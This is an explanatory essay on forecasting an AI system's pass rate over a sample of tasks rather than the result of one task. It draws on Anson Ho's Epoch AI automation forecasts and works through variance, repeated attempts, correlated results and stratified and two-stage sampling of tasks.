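# Forecasting the pass rate over a sample of tasks instead of the result of one task

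## The three things a forecast about tasks can be about

A forecaster can estimate the chance that a system will complete one task, or the share of a set of tasks of the same kind that it will complete, which is called the pass rate. Statisticians and psychologists have long studied the difference between judging one case and judging a proportion of cases. Much of the recent work is about artificial intelligence, because researchers and employers want to know when AI systems will be able to do particular jobs.

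### Three tasks from one job

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done, most of them his own, for Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI agents (programs that carry out many-step work on a computer) to complete it, and then forecast when they would succeed. A task counted as done if he would want to use the product in practice and the AI produced it on the first try, although a "first try" included two rounds of comments from staff.

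| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive web page for a complex economic model | A working page with wrong figures and missing parts | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a publishable article from supplied data | Readable, but with so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

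On these figures, how close AI seems to doing Ho's job depends on which task one asks about. The forecast chance of success reaches 50% in late 2027 for the web page and about a year later for the article. Success by the end of 2026 is forecast to be half as likely for the article as for the web page.

The evidence behind the forecasts differed too. For the web page, Ho used a measured trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ho expected that length to reach about a day by the end of 2026, and he guessed that the web page would take a person several days. For the article, he saw no trend to extend and relied on what he called "vibes-based forecasting". For the move to Substack, he noted that the lengths are 40 to 100 times shorter when a system has to operate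 a computer by looking at the screen, though they grow about as fast. The order of his dates also didn't match how hard the tasks are for a person. Ho finds writing an article a lot easier than building the web page, but he gave the article the later date.

Ho warned that the three tasks do not comprehensively represent his job, and that if AI learned to do all of them, he would probably just spend his time on other things. He wanted tasks that would be fairly difficult for current systems, but he was not looking for the ones hardest to automate. We therefore don't know whether the three are harder or easier for AI than the rest of his work, so an average over them is not an estimate for the whole job.

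Ho has not reported a second trial of the three tasks. On 1 December 2026, his publication page, Epoch AI's *Anson Ho*, listed work up to October but no new results for these tasks. His colleagues expanded the idea instead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of six AI models on 11 tasks, with one attempt per task and no human help. The tasks come from work at Epoch in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Two of these areas resemble some of Ho's tasks, but the test does not settle his forecasts, because they concern particular pieces of work.

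### Task, attempt, success probability, pass rate

A task is one piece of work with a stated criterion of success, such as "Write an article from these survey results that Ho would want to publish", rather than "writing" in general. A category is a group of tasks of the same kind, such as writing a report from a supplied dataset. Tasks in a category can still differ a great deal. For example, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* lists emails whose replies are hard to automate for unrelated reasons. To answer one about a possible job, the AI would have to know the recipient's interests and schedule, while a request for feedback would require expertise in the subject of the work.

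An attempt is one try at one task, ending in success or failure. Attempts at the same task can go differently. When Ho had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, move his article through a browser extension, it copied the text block by block. After he restarted it, it scrolled down the page and read the text from screenshots, which was worse. The success probability of a task is the share of attempts that would succeed if the same system tried it very many times under the same conditions. Nobody can observe this number directly, but people often estimate it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, which means a success probability above one half.

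A forecaster's probability, such as Ho's 10% for the web page, expresses his confidence that an event will happen. Quite different beliefs could lie behind that 10%. He might think there is one chance in ten that a system will exist by December that rebuilds the page almost every time. Or he might be sure that the best system that month will succeed on one attempt in ten. A second attempt would add almost nothing to the chance of success under the first belief, but would nearly double it under the second.

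The pass rate of a sample is the share of attempts at its tasks that succeed, with each task counting equally unless the tasks are weighted. Unlike an average mark, it counts only whole successes. In the exercise that Hong and colleagues describe, the leading models' products satisfied an average of 65% of the items on a grading sheet, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those products if an employee had submitted it. The pass rate was therefore zero if success means acceptance as submitted.

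Resolution is the procedure that settles the answer to a forecasting question. Ho's forecasts are resolved by his own judgement, and his wording leaves room for interpretation. He gives the article 5% twice, once as the chance that AI will produce something he would want to use and once as the chance that it will be "better at writing these posts than me". He could easily want to use an article that is no better than his own. Such looseness is hard to avoid when a task's product is hard to grade, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) cites the web page and the article as examples of such tasks.

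### Three targets

A forecast can be about any of three things: the result on one named task, the pass rate on a fixed sample of tasks, or the pass rate in a task population.

Each row of Ho's table is a forecast about a named task, and the answer will be yes or no. The forecaster knows exactly what the work is and can look at how current systems fail at it and reason about the particular obstacle, as Ho did with the numerical routines behind the economic model and with Substack's footnotes.

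A fixed sample is a list of tasks chosen in advance. The Remote Labor Index, for example, consists of real projects from freelancing platforms, and people grade the AI's product against a human's (Epoch AI, *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, 2026). According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, the success rate on it rose from 2.5% at its launch in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. If the list stays the same, someone forecasting the rate for July 2027 has to predict how well the AI systems of that date will do on these projects, but not which projects will be included.

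A forecast about a sample of tasks is a forecast of a share, which is easy to confuse with a chance because both are given as percentages. "AI will complete 10% of these projects" is a forecast of how many projects AI will complete, while "There is a 10% chance that AI will complete this project" is about whether it will complete a particular one. Ho's three chances average about 8%, so he should expect a pass rate of 8% over his three tasks. But AI can only complete none, one, two or all three of them, and his figures imply at least a 75% chance that it completes none, so that result would not show that the 8% forecast was wrong.

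The question in the title of Ho's article is about a task population, rather than a named task or a fixed list. A task population is all the tasks the forecast is meant to cover, each weighted by how much it counts. For a job, that means everything the person does, weighted perhaps by hours or by value. The population pass rate is the weighted average of the tasks' success probabilities.

People rarely have a list of the whole population of tasks. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Ho and two colleagues tried to write one for research at AI companies. They listed over sixty tasks in six categories, partly so that forecasters could track the fraction that AI has automated and would be less tempted to extend whatever trend is easiest to measure. That fraction still depends on how the tasks are divided. Ho and his colleagues split a task in two whenever they thought AI would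 plausibly automate its parts at very different times. A list divided differently would give a different fraction for the same systems on the same day, unless the weights on the tasks made up for it.

A forecaster can easily slide from one target to another. Ho forecast the rebuilding of one web page, then guessed that Epoch's web developers would keep producing interfaces of similar complexity. After testing one article, he referred to "these posts". Both guesses are reasonable, but each is about a category and rests on only one tested task.

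Researchers at Epoch AI disagree somewhat about how far a result generalises to other tasks. In Epoch's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads its work on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), argued that, cheating aside, one can safely infer that a system that succeeds on a benchmark will handle tasks like the ones in it. His colleague Tom Adamczewski accepted this but asked what counts as "very similar", since in practice people want to generalise further and nobody can say exactly how far is too far. This is the main difficulty for a population forecast, because testers can only try a sample of tasks, and whether its pass rate is representative of the rest depends on how they chose it.

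### What "more stable" can mean

People usually forecast a pass rate because it is more stable than a single result. "Stable" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one does not establish the others.

Forecasting a pass rate instead of the result of one task can mean forecasting an outcome that varies less. One attempt at one task either succeeds or fails. Over fifty tasks, an unlucky failure on one and a lucky success on another partly cancel, so the pass rate usually lands closer to its expected value. How much closer depends on the variance of each task's result and on whether the tasks tend to succeed and fail together.

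It can also mean that the forecast depends less on which task someone happened to draw. Ho's table shows this instability even before any forecast is resolved, since changing the task moves the date of even odds from late 2027 to early 2029. If he had forecast the pass rate over thirty tasks from his job, swapping one for another would have moved his figure only slightly.

Or it can mean that we learn more about the category once we know the answer. Suppose an AI system rebuilds the web page to Ho's satisfaction in December 2026. His readers learn that AI can rebuild that page, and a little about other pages. If the system had rebuilt fourteen out of twenty varied pages, they would have a much better idea of what to expect from the next one.

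These properties often occur together, but not always. A task far beyond every current system has a steady outcome because every attempt fails, but that failure is little evidence about the easier tasks in its category. If a forecaster gives every task the same figure without reading any of them, the forecast doesn't depend on which tasks are drawn, but the result on each task is still all-or-nothing. A sample can also give a steady pass rate that misrepresents the population. Hong and colleagues dropped the chart-making task from their collection because AI could now mostly do it. That is sensible if the aim is to find out where models still fail, but the pass rate over the remaining tasks will understate how much of the original collection AI can do, however many times the test is repeated.

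A forecast about one named task can still be the right one to make. If Epoch needs to know whether it can leave a particular web page to an AI system next winter, the forecast should be about that page, and the pass rate over twenty other pages is at most useful background. On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham makes a similar point about a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems. Each of those problems is one that some mathematician wants solved for its own sake, so a solution matters whether or not it helps predict anything about the next problem.

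A single task can also be enough when the question is whether something is possible. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent develop a simple iPhone application and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The trial cost about $1,000, and the researchers note that repeating such experiments hundreds of times isn't feasible. They argue that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance, and that one success is enough for an early warning. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, and they advise app stores to prepare for automated spam. They also caution that when the probability of success is low, one success may show that a task is feasible but be little evidence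 of what the agent would do on a typical attempt.

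## Why a pass rate varies less than one result, and what averaging leaves

Suppose an AI system writes reports from clients' datasets. Half are tidy, and the system has a 90% chance of producing an acceptable report from any one of them in one attempt. The other half need cleaning first, which lowers the chance to 30%. The population pass rate is therefore 60%. If a tester draws one dataset at random and lets the system try once, the pass rate will be 0% or 100%, but with fifty datasets and one attempt at each, it will usually be between 50% and 70%.

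Averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of luck in which tasks are drawn and how each attempt goes. Forecasters are usually also unsure whether the population pass rate is 60%, and averaging does not reduce that uncertainty.

### How the variance falls

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its expected value. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and it is easier to read because it is in the same units as the pass rate. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, an attempt with success probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). That is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a tidy dataset and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for an untidy one, so the average attempt noise is 0.15. The tasks also differ from each other. Every success probability is 0.3 away from the mean of 0.6, so the spread across tasks is 0.3² = 0.09. (It is a coincidence that 0.09 appears twice.)

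By the law of total variance, the variance of a result is the average variance within a task plus the variance of the expected result across tasks. The two add because luck in the attempts averages out to zero on every task. One attempt at one randomly drawn task therefore has a variance of 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.49. For a forecaster who has looked at the dataset and knows which kind it is, only the variance from the attempt remains, which is 0.15 on average.

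Suppose the tester draws M tasks independently and the system makes N attempts at each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the variance of the pass rate for this case in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Their derivation uses the fact that the average of M independent quantities with the same variance has 1/M of the variance of one. The variances add up, so the sum has M times the variance of one, and dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M².

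Start with the tasks held fixed. Averaging N attempts at a task divides its attempt noise by N, and averaging over the M tasks divides it by M again. Next, let the tasks vary, but imagine that the tester knows each task's success probability exactly. The pass rate is then an average of M independently drawn success probabilities, so its variance is the spread across tasks divided by M. By the law of total variance, the two parts add up:

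variance of the pass rate = (spread across tasks + average attempt noise / N) / M

With ten tasks and one attempt at each, the variance in the example is 0.24 / 10 = 0.024 and the standard deviation is 0.155, less than a third of the 0.49 for a single result.

Miller (2024) had already applied the same decomposition to tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) uses it for robots, with randomly sampled physical configurations in place of tasks.

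### New tasks or repeated attempts

In the formula, M divides both the spread and the attempt noise, while N divides only the attempt noise. If the tester draws one dataset and lets the system try it endlessly, the attempt noise disappears but the spread leaves a standard deviation of 0.30, almost twice the figure for ten datasets tried once each. Even endless attempts at ten datasets leave a standard deviation of 0.095. In the robotics paper's words, "no amount of per-configuration repetition can beat this floor".

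Repeating attempts can still be sensible. Ten tasks tried five times each give a variance of (0.09 + 0.15/5) / 10 = 0.012, and twenty tasks tried once give the same variance, 0.24 / 20 = 0.012, so both designs have a standard deviation of 0.11. The twenty tasks need only 20 attempts instead of 50, but somebody has to find ten more datasets and decide what an acceptable report on each would be. The two designs cost the same if preparing a task costs as much as three attempts. If preparing a task costs more than that, which is likely when an expert has to write it, ten tasks tried five times are cheaper.

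A tester who counts repeated attempts as separate tasks will underestimate the uncertainty in the pass rate. Milletarì and Kundu show this in a simulation. They drew 20 success probabilities at random between 0 and 1, one for each task, and simulated 20 attempts at each task. The pass rate over all 400 attempts was 48%. They then calculated its standard error, which is the estimated standard deviation of the pass rate, in two ways. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 tasks gave 0.025. Keeping track of which attempts belonged to which task gave 0.073, almost three times as much. The usual 95% interval for the population pass rate is 43% to 53% with the wrong standard error and 34% to 63% with the right one. When they increased the number of attempts per task to 100, the wrong standard error kept shrinking, although the simulation still contained only 20 tasks.

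How much repeated attempts help depends on how different the tasks are. With one attempt per task, these differences don't affect the variance, because the spread and the average attempt noise always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean success probability. The spread is the average of p² minus μ², and the average attempt noise is μ minus the average of p², so the average of p² cancels. Any population with a mean of 0.6 therefore has a total of 0.24, but the split between spread and attempt noise can vary.

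| Task population with a mean of 0.6 | Spread | Attempt noise | Standard deviation, ten tasks tried once | Standard deviation, ten tasks tried five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 60% of the time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.155 | 0.07 |
| Half succeed 90% of the time, half 30% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.155 | 0.11 |
| 60% of tasks always succeed, the rest never | 0.24 | 0 | 0.155 | 0.155 |

If all the tasks are equally hard, a second attempt at an old task is as informative about the pass rate as a first attempt at a new one. If the system always succeeds or always fails on any given task, a second attempt adds no information. A tester who makes one attempt per task can't tell which of these cases applies.

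Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a particular U-shaped curve fits the success probabilities of language models on benchmark questions well. On this curve, a model nearly always or nearly never succeeds on many questions, and fewer questions lie in between. The spread of success probabilities and the attempt noise are then equal, so repeating attempts can at most halve the variance. Miller works through the case where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, two attempts per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

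Wang also reports that attempt noise is typically larger than spread, but this finding concerns the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. A question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other too, so much of the spread cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. None of it cancels when a forecaster wants to know the pass rate of a single system.

Testers can reduce attempt noise by lowering a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, but Miller advises against doing so for this purpose. At zero temperature, the model always picks the most likely word. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, it always succeeds on the questions it used to get right more than half the time and always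 fails on the others. The attempt noise vanishes, but the spread triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the total for one attempt does not change. If the success probabilities are not symmetrical around one half, lowering the temperature also changes the mean, so the tester is measuring a different system. Wang saw a similar shift when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Attempt noise was the larger part at a temperature of 0.8 and spread was the larger part at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

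### The tasks tested and the tasks they stand for

Whether the spread matters depends on whether the forecast is about a fixed list of tasks or the population they came from. Milletarì and Kundu point out that enough attempts can make the uncertainty about the pass rate on a fixed benchmark as small as one likes. More attempts can't do this for the population, because even someone who knew the success probability of every task in the benchmark would not know the probabilities for tasks outside it.

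The pass rate on ten particular datasets, five tidy and five untidy, has a standard deviation of 0.12 with one attempt at each and 0.012 with a hundred. If the ten are instead drawn at random to estimate the pass rate on all datasets, the standard deviation is 0.155 with one attempt at each and 0.096 with a hundred. More attempts soon stop reducing this second figure much, because the random draw of datasets accounts for nearly all of the remaining variance.

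Sometimes the fixed list is all that matters. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are published, where a learner only needs to know those questions.

Even a careful analysis of a fixed list of tasks can be mistaken for a result about the population. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays completed results in different orders to examine how small a part of a benchmark would have led to the same decision as the whole. The paper states that this does not estimate performance on future tasks, since every replay reshuffles the same record. Such an estimate would require an explicit account of how tasks are drawn, and results from tasks drawn that way.

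Milletarì and Kundu's formula contains such an account, since it assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population. They call this a modelling assumption, which may not hold for deliberately selected tasks. If we accept it, their measurements also indicate how large the spread is in practice. They tested the language model Qwen3.8-27B on about 100 tasks in each of five areas of business, such as booking and banking support. Before further training, its pass rates ranged from 46% to 64%, with standard errors between 0.030 and 0.041. Squaring the standard errors and multiplying by the number of tasks gives a variance of roughly 0.09 to 0.16 between the observed pass rates of individual tasks. A little of that is attempt noise left after the repeated attempts. The spread of 0.09 in the datasets example is therefore not exaggerated, and it may be too small for some kinds of work.

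### When tasks succeed and fail together

Independence is also a strong assumption because tasks often come in groups, and a system that fails on one member of a group will probably fail on the others. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text. Miller calculated that the standard error of an Anthropic model's score on DROP was 0.44 points if the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points if he allowed for questions that share a passage. The variance was about nine times larger, so the 9,622 questions gave about as precise an estimate as roughly 1,000 independent ones would have. On another reading test, RACE-H, the same correction raised the standard error by only 10%, so how much grouping matters depends on the test.

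A forecaster has a more general version of this problem, because the result of every task in the sample depends on a population pass rate that he does not know. Suppose the question about reports from datasets concerns next year's AI systems. The forecaster thinks the best system will have a 90% chance of success on some of the datasets and a 30% chance on the rest, and that the share with a 90% chance is equally likely to be a quarter or three quarters. The population pass rate will be 45% in the first case and 75% in the second. His mean forecast is still 60%, but if he draws a hundred datasets, the pass rate will be close to 45% or 75%, and hardly ever close to 60%.

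The shared uncertainty, V, is the variance of the forecaster's beliefs about the population pass rate. Here the rate is 0.15 away from the mean in both cases, so V = 0.15² = 0.0225. Real forecasters usually consider more than two possible rates. A standard deviation of 0.15 could also describe someone who thinks the rate is most likely around 60% and would be mildly surprised to see it below 40% or above 80%.

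We can find the variance of the sample pass rate by applying the law of total variance again, with the population pass rate in the role that the task had before. Call this rate R, and let the tester make one attempt at each of M tasks. If we knew R, the variance of the sample pass rate would be R(1 − R)/M. We don't, so we take the average of R(1 − R) over the forecaster's beliefs. The average of R is μ and the average of R² is μ² + V, so the average of R(1 − R) is μ − μ² − V, or μ(1 − μ) − V. To this part, divided by M, we add the variance of R itself, which is V:

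predictive variance = V + (μ(1 − μ) − V) / M

The first V is the only term in the formula that is not divided by M. With μ = 0.6 and V = 0.0225, the standard deviation falls from 0.49 for one task to 0.21 for ten and 0.157 for a hundred, but it can never be less than 0.15.

| Tasks, one attempt each | Standard deviation if the rate is known to be 60% | Standard deviation with shared uncertainty | Equivalent number of independent results |
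|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.21 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.157 | 9.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.15 | 10.7 |

For one task, V cancels out of the formula, and the standard deviation is 0.49 however uncertain the forecaster is about the population's pass rate. Someone who is sure that the rate is 60% and someone who thinks 45% and 75% are equally likely should give the same forecast for a single randomly drawn task. Their forecasts differ only when there are several tasks. The chance that the system completes three or fewer out of ten is 5% for the forecaster who is sure, but 13% for the one who is unsure. If the unsure forecaster calculates a range for the pass rate from the number of tasks alone, the range will be too narrow.

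The same applies to Ho's three tasks. On his figures, the chance that AI completes none of them is 77% if the results are independent, but it could be as high as 90% if one advance would let it complete all three. The chance that AI completes several would also be higher, while the expected pass rate would stay the same.

If the forecast is about the population pass rate itself, that rate's standard deviation is 0.15, however many tasks anyone draws. A larger sample brings the observed pass rate closer to the population rate, but it does not make the population rate easier to predict.

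### How many independent results a sample is worth

The last column of the table answers the question of how many results we would need, if they were independent and we knew the rate, to get an equally variable pass rate. The variance of n such results is μ(1 − μ)/n. Setting this equal to the predictive variance and solving for n gives

equivalent number = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ), where ρ = V / (μ(1 − μ))

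ρ is the correlation between the results on two different tasks, as seen by the forecaster. In the example it is 0.0225 / 0.24, or about 0.09. As M grows, the equivalent number of independent results approaches 1/ρ, or about 11. About ten tasks give half of that, and the next ninety add the equivalent of only a little more than four.

Survey researchers have long used this formula for interviews with several members of one household, whose answers resemble each other. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies it to a language model's repeated attempts at one problem and calls the limit of 1/ρ the correlation ceiling. Two attempts at the same randomly drawn dataset have a correlation of 0.09 / 0.24, or 0.375, because both depend on whether the dataset is tidy. The ceiling is therefore 1 / 0.375, or about 2.7, so even unlimited attempts at one dataset are worth fewer than three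 independent results. The same algebra applies to results on different tasks, which are correlated because they share a population pass rate.

Even a small correlation between draws puts a low limit on how much a large sample can help. Bay and Yearick point out that with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand draws are worth about ten independent ones. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources of information, such as advisers, whose errors are related. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

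In the extreme case, a forecaster thinks that next year's systems will be able to do either every task in a category or none of them. V then equals μ(1 − μ), the correlation is 1, and the pass rate over a hundred tasks is as uncertain as the result of one, so there is no point in asking about the pass rate instead. This belief is plausible for a category whose tasks all have the same obstacle, such as a website that AI agents can't yet log in to.

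A large sample is still useful to a forecaster with a lot of shared uncertainty. Its pass rate isn't much easier to predict beforehand, but he learns more about the population from it afterwards. Suppose his beliefs about the population's pass rate follow a beta distribution, the usual bell-like curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15. After he sees one result, the standard deviation will on average be about 0.14. After ten results it will be about 0.105, and after a hundred about 0.045. By then he has a good idea of what the system can do, even though the pass rate over those hundred tasks was about as hard to forecast as the population's.

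### Why the pace of progress is shared

When the forecast is for a future date, much of the shared uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI systems will improve. All the tasks in the sample will be attempted with the AI of that date, so if progress is faster than the forecaster expects, he will underestimate the success probability of most of them. Adding tasks to the sample doesn't reduce this error, because the same mistake about the pace of progress affects the new tasks too.

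The Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects, shows how large this uncertainty can be. Its success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in the nine months to July 2026, which means the odds of success (the number of successes per failure) grew about 7.5-fold. If the odds kept growing by that factor every nine months, the success rate in July 2027 would be about 74%. If the same growth took eighteen months, it would be about 42%. Neither figure is a prediction, and the odds could just as well grow faster or stop growing. The two figures differ by 32 percentage points. By comparison, if the population pass rate were known, the pass rate over a random sample of two hundred projects, with one attempt at each, would have a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points.

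Testing today's systems more thoroughly reduces only part of V. Suppose the forecaster's standard deviation is 0.15, and that uncertainty about the current system's pass rate would alone give a standard deviation of 0.06. The rest of his uncertainty is independent of this and comes from not knowing how much better the system's successors will be. If he tests the current system until he knows its pass rate exactly, the variance falls from 0.0225 to 0.0225 − 0.0036 = 0.0189, and the standard deviation falls from 0.15 to 0.137. To reduce it further, he needs evidence about how fast systems improve, such as how quickly pass rates on similar tasks have risen, or he can wait until the date is closer.

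One can reduce some kinds of shared variation by drawing a larger sample of whatever the tasks have in common. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) deals with one such case. Some AI models do better on one benchmark than on another relative to their rivals, so a ranking based on one benchmark may be wrong however many tasks it contains. The remedy is to spread the same number of tasks over more benchmarks, assuming that these are about equally informative and cost nothing extra to set up. Similarly, the remedy for DROP's problem is to use more passages with fewer questions about each. A forecaster can't do this with the pace of progress, because there is only one future and all the tasks share it.

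Some of the uncertainty about progress, though, concerns only one task or a few. Whether AI will be able to rebuild the figures of an economic model depends partly on how good it becomes at numerical work, and whether it can transfer footnotes to Substack depends partly on whether somebody builds a better connection to that website. Some of these obstacles will disappear earlier than the forecaster expects and others later, and these errors partly cancel over a varied sample. They belong to the part of the predictive variance that is divided by M. If the sample covers several categories of work, some uncertainty will also be common to one category but not the others. So the forecaster has to judge how much of the coming progress will be general. If he expects nearly all of it to be, ten tasks will give him most of the stability that a pass rate can offer. If he expects each task to depend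 on its own obstacle, the correlation is low and drawing many more is worthwhile.

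## How many tasks to draw from each category

Most jobs involve several kinds of work. Suppose the AI system that writes reports from clients' datasets also does four other kinds of work for the same firm, and each of the five categories makes up a fifth of the tasks.

| Category | Pass rate | Within-category noise |
|---|---|---|
| Moving finished reports to the firm's website | 30% | 0.21 |
| Building interactive charts | 50% | 0.25 |
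| Writing reports from clients' datasets | 60% | 0.24 |
| Answering clients' questions about a report | 70% | 0.21 |
| Making basic charts | 90% | 0.09 |

The population pass rate is still 60%. The last column gives p(1 − p), where p is the category's pass rate. This is the variance of one attempt at a task drawn at random from the category. It includes the spread across tasks and the attempt noise, and it averages 0.20. The five pass rates have a variance of 0.04. Adding 0.20 and 0.04 gives 0.24, the variance of one attempt at a task drawn at random from all the firm's work.

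A tester can always reduce the effect of the 0.20 by drawing more tasks. Whether the 0.04 matters depends on whether the five categories are all the work the firm has or the tester picked them from a long list to represent the rest.

### If the sample covers every category

Statisticians call categories strata when the sample includes tasks from all of them. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, a standard textbook on surveys, gives each stratum a weight equal to its share of the population. The estimate of the population pass rate is the weighted average of the categories' pass rates. Multiplying a quantity by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, so

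variance = sum over all categories of (weight² × within-category noise / tasks drawn from the category)

The variance between categories does not add to the variance of the sample pass rate, because every possible sample contains the same mix of hard and easy categories. In the example, each category has a weight of 1/5, so drawing m tasks from each gives a variance of 0.20 / (5m).

| Tasks per category | Tasks in total | Standard deviation, every category covered | Standard deviation, same total drawn from all the work at random |
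|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.115 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.089 | 0.098 |

Covering every category on purpose removes a sixth of the variance, so fifteen tasks spread evenly are worth eighteen drawn at random.

The table assumes the categories' pass rates are known. If a forecaster's shared uncertainty again has a standard deviation of 0.15 and affects all five categories about equally, the standard deviations become roughly 0.24 with one task per category, 0.19 with three and 0.17 with five. Going from one task per category to three is clearly worthwhile, but going from three to five gains little.

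A few tasks per category can give a fair estimate of the overall pass rate but a poor one for any single category. With three tasks, a category's observed pass rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. To distinguish a category with a 50% pass rate from one with a 70% pass rate, a tester would need about 46 tasks in each for the difference to be twice its standard deviation.

### Which categories get more tasks

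Suppose that reports make up 60% of the firm's work and the other four categories 10% each, and that the population pass rate is still 60%. If the tester draws thirty tasks, six from each category, the standard deviation is 0.125. Under proportional allocation, each category's share of the sample matches its share of the work, so he draws 18 reports and three tasks from each of the other categories, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.086.

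Neyman allocation makes the number of tasks in each category proportional to the category's weight times the standard deviation of one result in it. If every task takes the same resources to run, this gives the lowest variance for a given total number of tasks. With equal weights and 25 tasks, the five categories in the example would get 5, 6, 6, 5 and 3 tasks, and the standard deviation would be 0.088 instead of 0.089. The gain is tiny because the standard deviation of a single result is between 0.46 and 0.50 for any pass rate from 30% to 70%.

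Neyman allocation helps more when the system nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails in some categories. With two equally weighted categories that have pass rates of 50% and 98%, it draws 78% of the tasks from the first and reduces the variance by about a quarter compared with drawing equal numbers from each. But the tester has to guess the pass rates before measuring them. If the second category's pass rate turns out to be 50% too, the variance will be 46% higher than with equal numbers. Proportional allocation is safer unless the tester has good earlier results.

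Sometimes a tester can't tell which category a task belongs to until he has read it, for example when he draws from a log of requests that employees sent to an AI system. *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959) describes several ways to sample in this situation. One is to set a quota for each category, draw units one by one, and discard any whose category is already full. Another is to classify a larger sample, then drop units from the categories until they match Neyman's proportions. Both methods suit AI tasks if reading a task is much cheaper than running and grading it.

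The tester could also keep every task he drew and afterwards weight each category by its true share. In the example of five equal categories, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.096 with 25 tasks, hardly better than the 0.098 without sorting, because chance leaves some categories with only two or three tasks. With 100 tasks it gives 0.046, close to the 0.045 from fixing the number of tasks per category in advance.

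An allocation that suits the overall pass rate can leave too few tasks in the category somebody asks about. METR's set of 228 tasks contains only five that take a skilled person 16 hours or more. If such tasks made up 2% of the work a forecaster cared about, five would be about the right number for estimating the overall pass rate. But METR wants to estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, and for the strongest systems that length may fall within the range of those five tasks or above it. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was 8.5 to 55 hours, a more than sixfold range.

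METR's estimate also uses results on shorter tasks, but those don't directly measure how a system does on long ones. If a system completed three of the five long tasks, the usual exact 95% confidence interval for its pass rate on such tasks would be 15% to 95%. Repeating the same five tasks would reduce only the noise from variation between attempts. METR would need 25 long tasks to get a standard deviation of 0.1 in the measured pass rate if the true rate were 50%. If a skilled person had to do each task once to establish its length, that would take at least 400 hours.

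### If the categories are a sample

Now suppose that the firm's work falls into hundreds of categories and the tester drew these five at random. He may have drawn easy ones by luck. Statisticians call categories drawn this way clusters, and they call drawing clusters and then tasks within them two-stage sampling. Molefe (2022), in *Optimal allocation for equal probability two-stage design*, gives two reasons why surveys draw small areas first and then units within them: there may be a list of the areas but not of the units, and a sample concentrated in fewer places often costs less. Similarly, a manager can usually list the kinds of work in a department but not every task, and each new category may require another expert to judge the results.

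With n categories and m tasks from each, the variance is

variance = variance between categories / n + average within-category noise / (n × m)

| Design | Standard deviation if these are all the categories | Standard deviation if they are a sample from many |
|---|---|---|
| 5 categories, 1 task each | 0.20 | 0.219 |
| 5 categories, 3 tasks each | 0.115 | 0.146 |
| 5 categories, 5 tasks each | 0.089 | 0.126 |
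| 15 categories, 1 task each | – | 0.126 |

The pass rate over fifteen tasks from fifteen categories has about the same standard deviation as the pass rate over 25 tasks from five. With only five categories, the standard deviation can't fall below 0.089 however many tasks the tester draws, because the pass rate still depends on which categories he happened to draw.

The same data can therefore justify a narrower range for one claim than for another. The 11 tasks that Mantell and Stewart used came from five areas of work at Epoch. Suppose that these areas have the variances in the example, and that the tasks were drawn at random and spread as evenly as possible across the areas. The standard deviation would then be about 0.14 for a claim about these five areas, and about 0.16 for a claim about many areas from which these five were randomly sampled.

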